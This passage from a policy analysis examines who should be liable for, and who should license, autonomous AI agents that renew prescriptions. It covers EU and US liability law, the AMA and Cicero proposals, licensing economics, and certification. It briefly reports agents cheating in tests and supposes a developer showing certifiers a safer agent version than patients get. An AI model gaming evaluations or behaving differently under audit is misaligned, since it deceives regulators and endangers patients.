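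Either way, she has to prove that the double dose caused her bleed, and some patients on the right dose bleed too. If the double dose multiplies the risk of a bleed by *r*, the chance that the extra drug caused hers is roughly (*r* − 1)/*r*. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so *r* would have to exceed 2. If the higher dose raised her risk by half, the chance would be only a third, and she could lose against both the doctor and the developer even though everyone agreed that the dose was wrong.

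American product liability law poses two further obstacles to holding developers liable. Xu notes that in many states it is still unclear whether software counts as a product. Courts also apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer must warn the doctor instead of the patient. Xu argues that the doctrine fits language models badly because the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect a fabrication in fluent text. Contracts can also protect developers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

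If an agent prescribes without a doctor, a harmed patient's compensation may depend on whether the law treats the agent as a practitioner or a product. Suppose doctors make a serious dosing error in one renewal in 1,000, and an agent makes one in 10,000. A patient harmed by the agent could win under a malpractice standard, because a reasonable doctor would have avoided that error. Under a product standard, the company could argue that its product is ten times safer than the doctors it replaced and that no better design exists, and it might then pay her nothing.

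The malpractice standard seems better here. The company would have to pay for its errors, but it would make only a tenth as many as the doctors did, so it would still have a large cost advantage over them. The patient would also have the same rights whoever treated her.

Xu proposes basing liability on how much meaningful human review an agent receives in practice, whatever its official classification. In one example, a chatbot rates patients' risk of suicide, and clinicians accept 99% of its "low-risk" ratings. Xu would consider reclassifying the chatbot as autonomous, which could make the developer strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). The principle is sound, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself. If 99% of those ratings are correct, careful clinicians will also accept 99% of them. Planting errors in the review queue would show whether the clinicians were checking.

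### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive matters more now that the European Commission has given up on a separate AI Liability Directive. Xu says the Commission listed that proposal for withdrawal in 2025 because agreement seemed unlikely.

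Under the directive, an injured patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Proving this about a language model could be very hard for a patient, so the directive makes it easier. If she has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU AI Act's postponed high-risk rules can't yet support this presumption for medical devices, but the existing device rules can. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient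 may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Several other rules suit software that changes after sale:

- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a security update.
- A substantial update counts as putting a new product on the market, so an agent sold before December 9 can come under the new rules later.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use, takes on the manufacturer's liability.
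- Contracts can't exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person.

The last rule would make a clause like the one in Alabama much less useful to a developer. Companies still have one defense that may become important for AI. In most member states, a manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted how its model would fail, but a court should be skeptical if a few hundred test cases would have revealed the failure.

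The directive doesn't cover a doctor's own mistakes, which national law still governs. A European patient who received Xu's wrong dose could therefore sue the doctor for negligence and the developer over a defective product.

### Three ways to divide the liability

Bressman and colleagues, the AMA and the Cicero Institute each propose a different division of responsibility.

| Proposal | Error by a supervised agent | Error by an autonomous agent |
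| --- | --- | --- |
| Bressman and colleagues | The supervising clinician and the institution | Increasingly the developer |
| AMA | Each party, for the part it controlled | The developer or the health system, depending on who could have prevented the harm |
| Cicero bill | The licensed company, and any clinician who was negligent | The licensed company |

In a brief on October 29, 2026, the AMA proposed assigning responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of how the AI is developed and used is outside their control, according to *AI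 vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, under which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's legal losses.

Consider the second clinic's prescription agent, which now renews apixaban without a doctor's approval. A patient started on 5 mg at 76, when that was the right dose. She is now 82 and has lost weight, but the agent renews the old dose and no doctor sees the request. The developer could have added a dose check. The clinic could have kept its rule that sent patients over eighty to a doctor, which would probably have caught the mistake.

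Bressman's approach would put most of the loss on the developer, because the agent was working on its own. The AMA's test would divide it between the developer and the clinic, which seems fairer and would give both a reason to be more careful. The Cicero bill would start with the licensed company. If the developer held the license, it could have to pay for a loss the clinic caused by deleting a rule, unless its contract with the clinic said otherwise.

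The AMA went further in November. Bettelheim reports that it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use AI as intended and it injures patients. It also wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be responsible if they require a product that causes harm, and AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It is fair to protect a doctor whose hospital gives her no choice about the software. But a doctor who approves the wrong dose of apixaban without checking it has arguably used the software as intended, and under the October brief she would rightly be responsible for a judgment she could have made. A law that protected her anyway would give her less reason to check the dose.

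The Cicero Institute's bill requires each company to carry insurance comparable to that of human specialists, and gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. Those amounts may suit one surgeon, but copies of an agent share their mistakes, so a single fault could injure 30 patients before anyone noticed. If each had a claim worth $1 million, a $3 million policy would cover a tenth of the total. The bill requires companies to take the number of patients into account, but a state should set the minimum itself, based on how many people one fault could hurt before the company would detect it.

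The bill also limits the non-economic damages, such as those for pain, that patients can recover from companies in the provisional stage that substantially comply with the law. Each state would choose the amount. The limit wouldn't apply to gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct, and patients could still recover all their economic losses. The institute wants the limit to encourage companies to enter the market, and many states limit such damages for doctors too. But the limit applies when the agent has the shortest record. It also affects people without wages most, such as the 82-year-old, because their economic losses may be mostly medical bills.

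The bill also shields the company's medical director from automatic liability for what the agent does. Blaming one physician for each of 2,000 daily renewals would be unreasonable. But she oversees the safety rules and decides when the agent must hand over a case, so the bill should state plainly that she is liable if she does that job negligently.

Under all three proposals, the patient has to work out whether the developer, the clinic or a doctor could have prevented her injury, and the evidence is in logs and contracts that she has never seen. Xu suggests strict liability toward patients for the most autonomous systems, with the companies dividing the cost afterward. The European directive similarly lets an injured person recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies. An American state could require the license holder to pay the patient first, then let it recover what it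 can from the others. The license holder would have a strong reason to keep good logs, because without them it couldn't show that the clinic had deleted the rule.

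## Who would grant the licenses

The body that licenses AI agents would set the pass marks, limit what each agent may do and decide when to suspend one. Doctors fill most seats on state medical boards, and they could lose work to licensed agents. The companies that build the agents want licenses that are quick to get and broad in scope. Economists have long studied what happens when people with a stake in a market decide who may enter it, but nearly all their evidence is about human workers.

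### What licensing does to prices and quality

Licensing reduces the number of people who do the work. *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared workers on either side of borders between states that licensed an occupation and states that didn't, and found that licensing cut the supply of workers by 17% to 27% on average. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) studied occupations that only some states license, and estimated that licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. But customers valued licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the increase in prices.

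Whether customers get better work is less clear. The Obama administration's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing came with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. One of the quality studies, Kleiner and Kudrle's *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), used dental examinations of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with tougher licensing for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more.

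The best evidence in favor of licensing comes from a time when many practitioners had no training. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used these differences to estimate that licensing cut deaths among mothers by about 7%.

Most of the discouraging studies compare strict licensing with looser licensing, while the midwife study compares some licensing with none. A basic check seems to help most when practitioners vary widely and customers can't tell them apart, while further requirements seem mostly to add cost. AI agents today look more like the midwives than the dentists, because agents in Gray Swan's tests differed enormously in how often they cheated, and a patient using an app can't see those differences.

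Nurse practitioners are probably the closest precedent, because they too are a newer kind of practitioner doing some of a doctor's work. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that tighter state limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But *The Productivity of Professions* (David Chan and Yiqun Chen, 2022), which used the nearly random assignment of patients in veterans' emergency departments, found that nurse practitioners used more resources than physicians and got worse results on average. Even so, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Doctors who opposed independent practice for nurse practitioners were therefore protecting their incomes but also had a point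 about quality, though a rule for the whole profession was a crude way to act on it.

A license for AI would restrict supply differently. Developers can copy a licensed agent, so the license limits the number of competing companies rather than the amount of care. Suppose it costs $2 million to get an agent through its examination and supervised practice. In the first year, a company that handles 10 million renewals pays 20 cents per renewal. A start-up with 100,000 renewals pays $20 per renewal, five times what Doctronic charges patients in Utah. If fifty states each required a $2 million process, even the large company would pay $10 per renewal. Companies that want easy entry today may come to favor strict licensing once they have their licenses.

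### North Carolina's dental board

In the 1990s, dentists in North Carolina started whitening teeth, and by about 2003 salons and mall kiosks were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices rather than harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. The kiosks closed after the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whiteners and their suppliers to stop and also wrote to shopping malls.

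The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as competitors agreeing to drive out their rivals, which antitrust law forbids. The board replied that it was exempt because it was part of the state. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market. Justice Alito, dissenting, argued that the board was exempt simply because it was a state agency. He also warned that the majority had not said how many practitioners it takes to control a board.

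A dispute in Texas soon tested the ruling. The Texas Medical Board, with 12 physicians among its 19 members, had adopted a rule that generally required doctors to see a patient in person before prescribing. Teladoc, which offers consultations by phone and video, sued under antitrust law. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2015 and later refused to dismiss the case. In 2017 the Texas legislature changed the law to allow such consultations, and Teladoc dropped its suit.

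A medical board that ordered an AI company to stop renewing prescriptions could face a similar suit. The company would still have to prove an antitrust violation, but the board would not automatically share the state's immunity from antitrust law. Utah already has something like the check the Court wanted. When its medical board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot pending further discussion, the decision belonged to officials at the Department of Commerce, who refused. The weakness was that the department had helped to run the pilot.

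Antitrust law protects competition, so it is much better at stopping a board from keeping good agents out than from letting bad ones in. A company can sue over its exclusion, but a patient harmed by a careless approval would need some other claim.

### The Cicero bill's advisory board

The August version of the Cicero Institute's bill mainly guards against exclusion. It creates a nine-member advisory board. The governor appoints the members and can remove them at any time without giving a reason. Four must be licensed health professionals with at least five years of practice, and one represents the public. The other four need expertise in a field such as AI, ethics, patient safety or health administration. No seat is reserved for a physician or an AI specialist. The head of the state's licensing division makes the final decision on each license.

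The board's main power is to block new restrictions. A general rule, benchmark or licensing condition needs a two-thirds vote if it materially narrows what agents may do or creates a new barrier to entry. The division's director must also find substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that no milder rule would deal with it.

A tougher safety test would need a two-thirds vote, or six of the nine members, so the four health professionals and the public member would still need one vote from the remaining four. An ordinary recommendation, such as one to grant a license, needs only a majority of the members present. Because five members are enough for a meeting, it can pass with three votes.

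The institute justifies the supermajority by saying that limits on AI should come from "safety data, not professional turf wars". North Carolina's dentists show that the worry is reasonable. The bill also limits members to two consecutive terms, to discourage capture by the industry. But it doesn't stop someone with shares in a licensed company from serving, although a state's general ethics law might. Another weakness is that the governor can remove members at will, so a company could lobby the governor to remove members who oppose it.

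The bill's treatment of benchmarks strengthens Bihorac's criticism that the supermajority serves AI companies. Suppose the state sets a pass mark of 95% and then learns that agents that meet it miss too many dangerous interactions. Raising the mark would probably count as a new barrier, so it would need six votes and strong evidence of harm. That evidence could take a long time to gather, because ruling out a serious error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviewed cases. A simple amendment would let the director raise safety benchmarks by the ordinary process and keep the two-thirds vote for rules that exclude agents from a whole kind of work.

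### A license by default after 90 days

Under the bill, the director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide on it. A full ethics review of research on patients can add another 30 days. If the director misses the deadline, the company can automatically get a provisional license by having one of its officials swear, under penalty of perjury, that the company meets the minimum requirements for insurance, bonding, safety, reporting and compliance. The provisional license lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first.

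The institute wants to prevent what it calls "bureaucratic pocket vetoes", in which an agency blocks an application by never answering it. It argues that shortages of doctors and long waits already harm patients, and that delay can prolong that harm. It also expects AI to enter health care whatever legislators do, either inside a regulated system or through unregulated apps.

A deadline is a good idea, and 90 days is enough time for a well-staffed office. Ten physicians could mark 30,000 test cases in under four weeks. The default is dangerous because an agent handling 2,000 renewals a day could complete 180,000 in its 90 days without any official having judged it safe. The FDA also aims to review most Class II devices within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, but a device can't go on the market just because the decision is late.

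An official's oath helps with facts the official knows, such as whether the company has insurance. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent recognizes a stroke, since an honest official can be wrong about that. A state could keep the deadline but choose a safer default, such as a refund of the fee, an automatic hearing before a judge, or a license under which a doctor approves every action.

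### Other boards and other states

The bill gives the division's director exclusive authority over licensed AI companies. Other licensing boards may not make rules that restrict the use of a licensed agent. Supporters can cite North Carolina again, where the dental board acted against the shopping malls as well as the kiosks in them. A medical board could similarly make an AI license useless by disciplining any doctor who accepted referrals from the agent.

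However, the rule also excludes the people who know the most about unsafe prescribing. The state could let the medical board advise on licenses without letting it veto them. The board would see the test results, publish its opinion and get a written answer from the director before any license took effect.

Under the bill's reciprocity rule, which has had less attention, the director must license a company that holds an unrestricted authorization for similar services in another state, normally without the two-year provisional stage. There are exceptions if the other state's rules protect patients materially less, if the company is in trouble there, or if it asks for broader powers than it has there. The rule would avoid a lot of duplicate testing. It would also encourage companies to start in the most lenient state and then expand to others. To refuse a license on the ground of that leniency,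 each director would need evidence that the first state's rules protected patients materially less.

### The AMA's case against licensing AI

The AMA would keep AI out of the licensing system. The March resolution from its private-practice section, AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), cites the Cicero bill and Utah's Doctronic pilot. It asks for one model law against independent licenses for AI and another that would forbid using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The first is oddly aimed at the Federation of State Medical Boards, which advises state boards but doesn't issue licenses.

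In June, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy that AI tools should work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. They also asked for a study of how states might license autonomous AI, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report. The American Academy of Family Physicians wanted to study the question before adopting a policy. In the press release for its November policy against licensing AI as a physician, the AMA distinguished between AI as a tool that supports health care and the practice of medicine.

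The AMA's first reason is that AI makes mistakes a doctor would catch. One delegate passed on a story about a program that diagnosed diabetes after mistaking a patient's hemoglobin reading of 11.2 for hemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar. This is a secondhand anecdote about a single error, and doctors misread results too, so it supports careful testing more than it supports a ban.

The AMA also argues that care depends on a person who knows the patient. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in June that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs", as the AMA reported. This argument is persuasive for patients with a regular doctor, but less so for those who have no doctor or whose doctor renews prescriptions without much review.

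A delegate from Rhode Island, Leanna Knight, gave the most serious reason. She feared that companies would deploy AI mostly in underserved communities, so that poorer patients got "algorithmic care" while others saw doctors. The Cicero bill makes this quite likely, because it lets states confine new agents to areas with a shortage of health professionals. Agents could do the most good in those areas, but patients there are also least able to refuse them. A state could reduce the unfairness by requiring early trials in well-served areas too, where patients can easily get a second opinion.

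Existing AMA policy, which the private-practice proposal reprints, is less absolute than the November headline. It calls for a qualified physician to be able to override the software "with few exceptions", and for developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis and treatment to accept liability and carry insurance. Taken literally, a rule that AI can't be licensed *as a physician* also doesn't rule out the limited licenses that Bergman and Cicero propose, since both proposals would create a new class of license. The AMA's October framework already uses "licensure" to mean permission to fill a defined clinical role.

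The AMA does want government oversight, and in October it called for the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to its risk. Its position is fairly coherent, since the FDA would check the tool and a licensed doctor would answer for using it. This works well as long as there is a doctor, but the proposals for autonomous agents exist largely because some places don't have one.

### State boards, a federal office and private certifiers

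A state could have its medical board grant the licenses, Congress could create the federal office that Bergman and colleagues propose, or the law could accept certificates from private companies paid by the applicants.

| Licensing body | Expertise | Independence | Access to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State medical board | Strong on medicine, weak on software | Members may compete with the agents | Weak, especially in small states |
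| Federal office | Could hire both kinds of expert | Exposed to politics and to companies that pay its fees | Strong, if Congress lets it demand access |
| Private certifier paid by the applicant | Potentially excellent | Poor, unless someone else chooses and pays it | Whatever the applicant agrees to |

Doctors trust state boards, which have decades of experience with complaints, but few boards could afford a team that knows how language models fail. If testing a widely used agent takes 20 specialists, fifty states would need 1,000 to repeat the same work. A small state also has little leverage over a large developer. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, told Tanner that companies facing fifty sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it".

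Bergman's federal office would avoid duplication. It could keep a secret bank of test cases, run models on its own computers and require developers to notify it before changing anything. Developers would also find it harder to ignore than a single state such as Vermont.

The office would have its own conflict of interest, because it would depend on fees from the developers it judged. The FDA accepts a similar compromise, getting nearly half its budget from industry fees, but the new office would rely on a single industry. Its mistakes would also affect the whole country, so a second testing team would help. If each team independently misses 10% of dangerous faults, only 1% will get past both. Two good teams would probably catch more than fifty under-resourced ones that all used the same test.

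Private certifiers can hire quickly and pay well, and the Cicero bill lets the director accept independent accreditation as evidence that an agent meets its benchmarks. The bill doesn't specify who chooses the accreditor or who pays, and an experiment in India suggests that these details matter a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

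Medicine has had a similar failure. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. An AI developer could likewise give its certifier a more careful version of the agent than its customers use.

Private review can still match public review when the government sets the standards. American hospitals that want Medicare payments can pay a private accreditor or have a state agency inspect them. *Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared about 4,400 hospitals. At the accredited hospitals, 10.2% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 10.6% at the state-inspected ones. The difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.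 This is only moderate evidence, because hospitals that choose accreditation may differ in other ways.

Licensing would probably work best if a federal office and the states shared it. The federal office would write the tests, assign certifiers at random and pay them from a pool of applicants' fees. States would decide which work agents may do, and could keep their own power to suspend licenses. Medical licensing already works partly this way, since every state board relies on the same national examination.

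### State medicine and federal devices

Any such arrangement has to fit the constitutional division of power between the states and the federal government. The states regulate who may practice medicine, and the Supreme Court has protected that power. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), it ruled that the US attorney general couldn't use federal drug law to stop Oregon's doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under the state's assisted dying law. Congress also bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient.

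Congress has barred states from adding their own safety requirements to the ones the FDA imposes on a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this bar strictly to devices with premarket approval, blocking most injury suits over their design. An agent with premarket approval might therefore be exempt from a state's extra tests and protected from many patient lawsuits. The bar is weaker for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble older ones.

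So the answer depends on whether the prescription agent is practicing medicine or is a device, and it seems to be a device used to practice medicine. The Cicero bill tries to separate the cases with two classes of license. Class B is for services whose software has FDA clearance or approval, and clearance for the same use makes a company automatically eligible. Class A is for services that don't rely on the FDA, which the bill compares to tests a laboratory develops and runs itself. The comparison is clever because in March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated those tests as devices, reasoning that the testing was a professional service.

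It may not carry over, however, because trained people run a laboratory's tests, while an autonomous agent is software doing the job alone. When Congress excluded certain medical software from the definition of a device in 2016, it implied that other medical software could be a device. By its own terms, the bill authorizes nothing that federal law expressly prohibits, so a Class A company would still be at legal risk if the FDA decided to act.

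The federal government can also withhold money. It normally provides at least half the funding for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Under the bill, a state can't claim federal matching funds for an AI company's Medicaid services until the federal government confirms that the services are eligible. Until then, the state would have to pay their whole cost itself.

Federal law also requires a prescription to come from a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer the drug. A state license might satisfy this requirement if courts accepted software as a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act would count AI systems as practitioners if the state allowed them to prescribe and the FDA had authorized them.

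### What states did in 2026

States are passing laws on AI in health care without waiting for Congress. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills in the first half of 2026, and governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July, according to Manatt Health figures that Tanner reports. Many of these laws don't concern licensing, and some, such as the bans on AI therapy, prohibit a use of AI instead of licensing it.

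The federal government has tried to slow state regulation of AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it. That December, an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, though an order can't cancel a state law by itself. The department is less likely to challenge a law that invites AI companies in than one that keeps them out.

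Anderson expects a patchwork of state rules for the next one to two years and hopes for a federal framework. His group is trying to make the states' rules more consistent, but the states would also need to agree on a standard. Anderson asked whether a sepsis algorithm should be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate to be good enough, and said that nobody knows. The states could easily set different standards, and a patient who moved to another state might find that her agent was illegal there.
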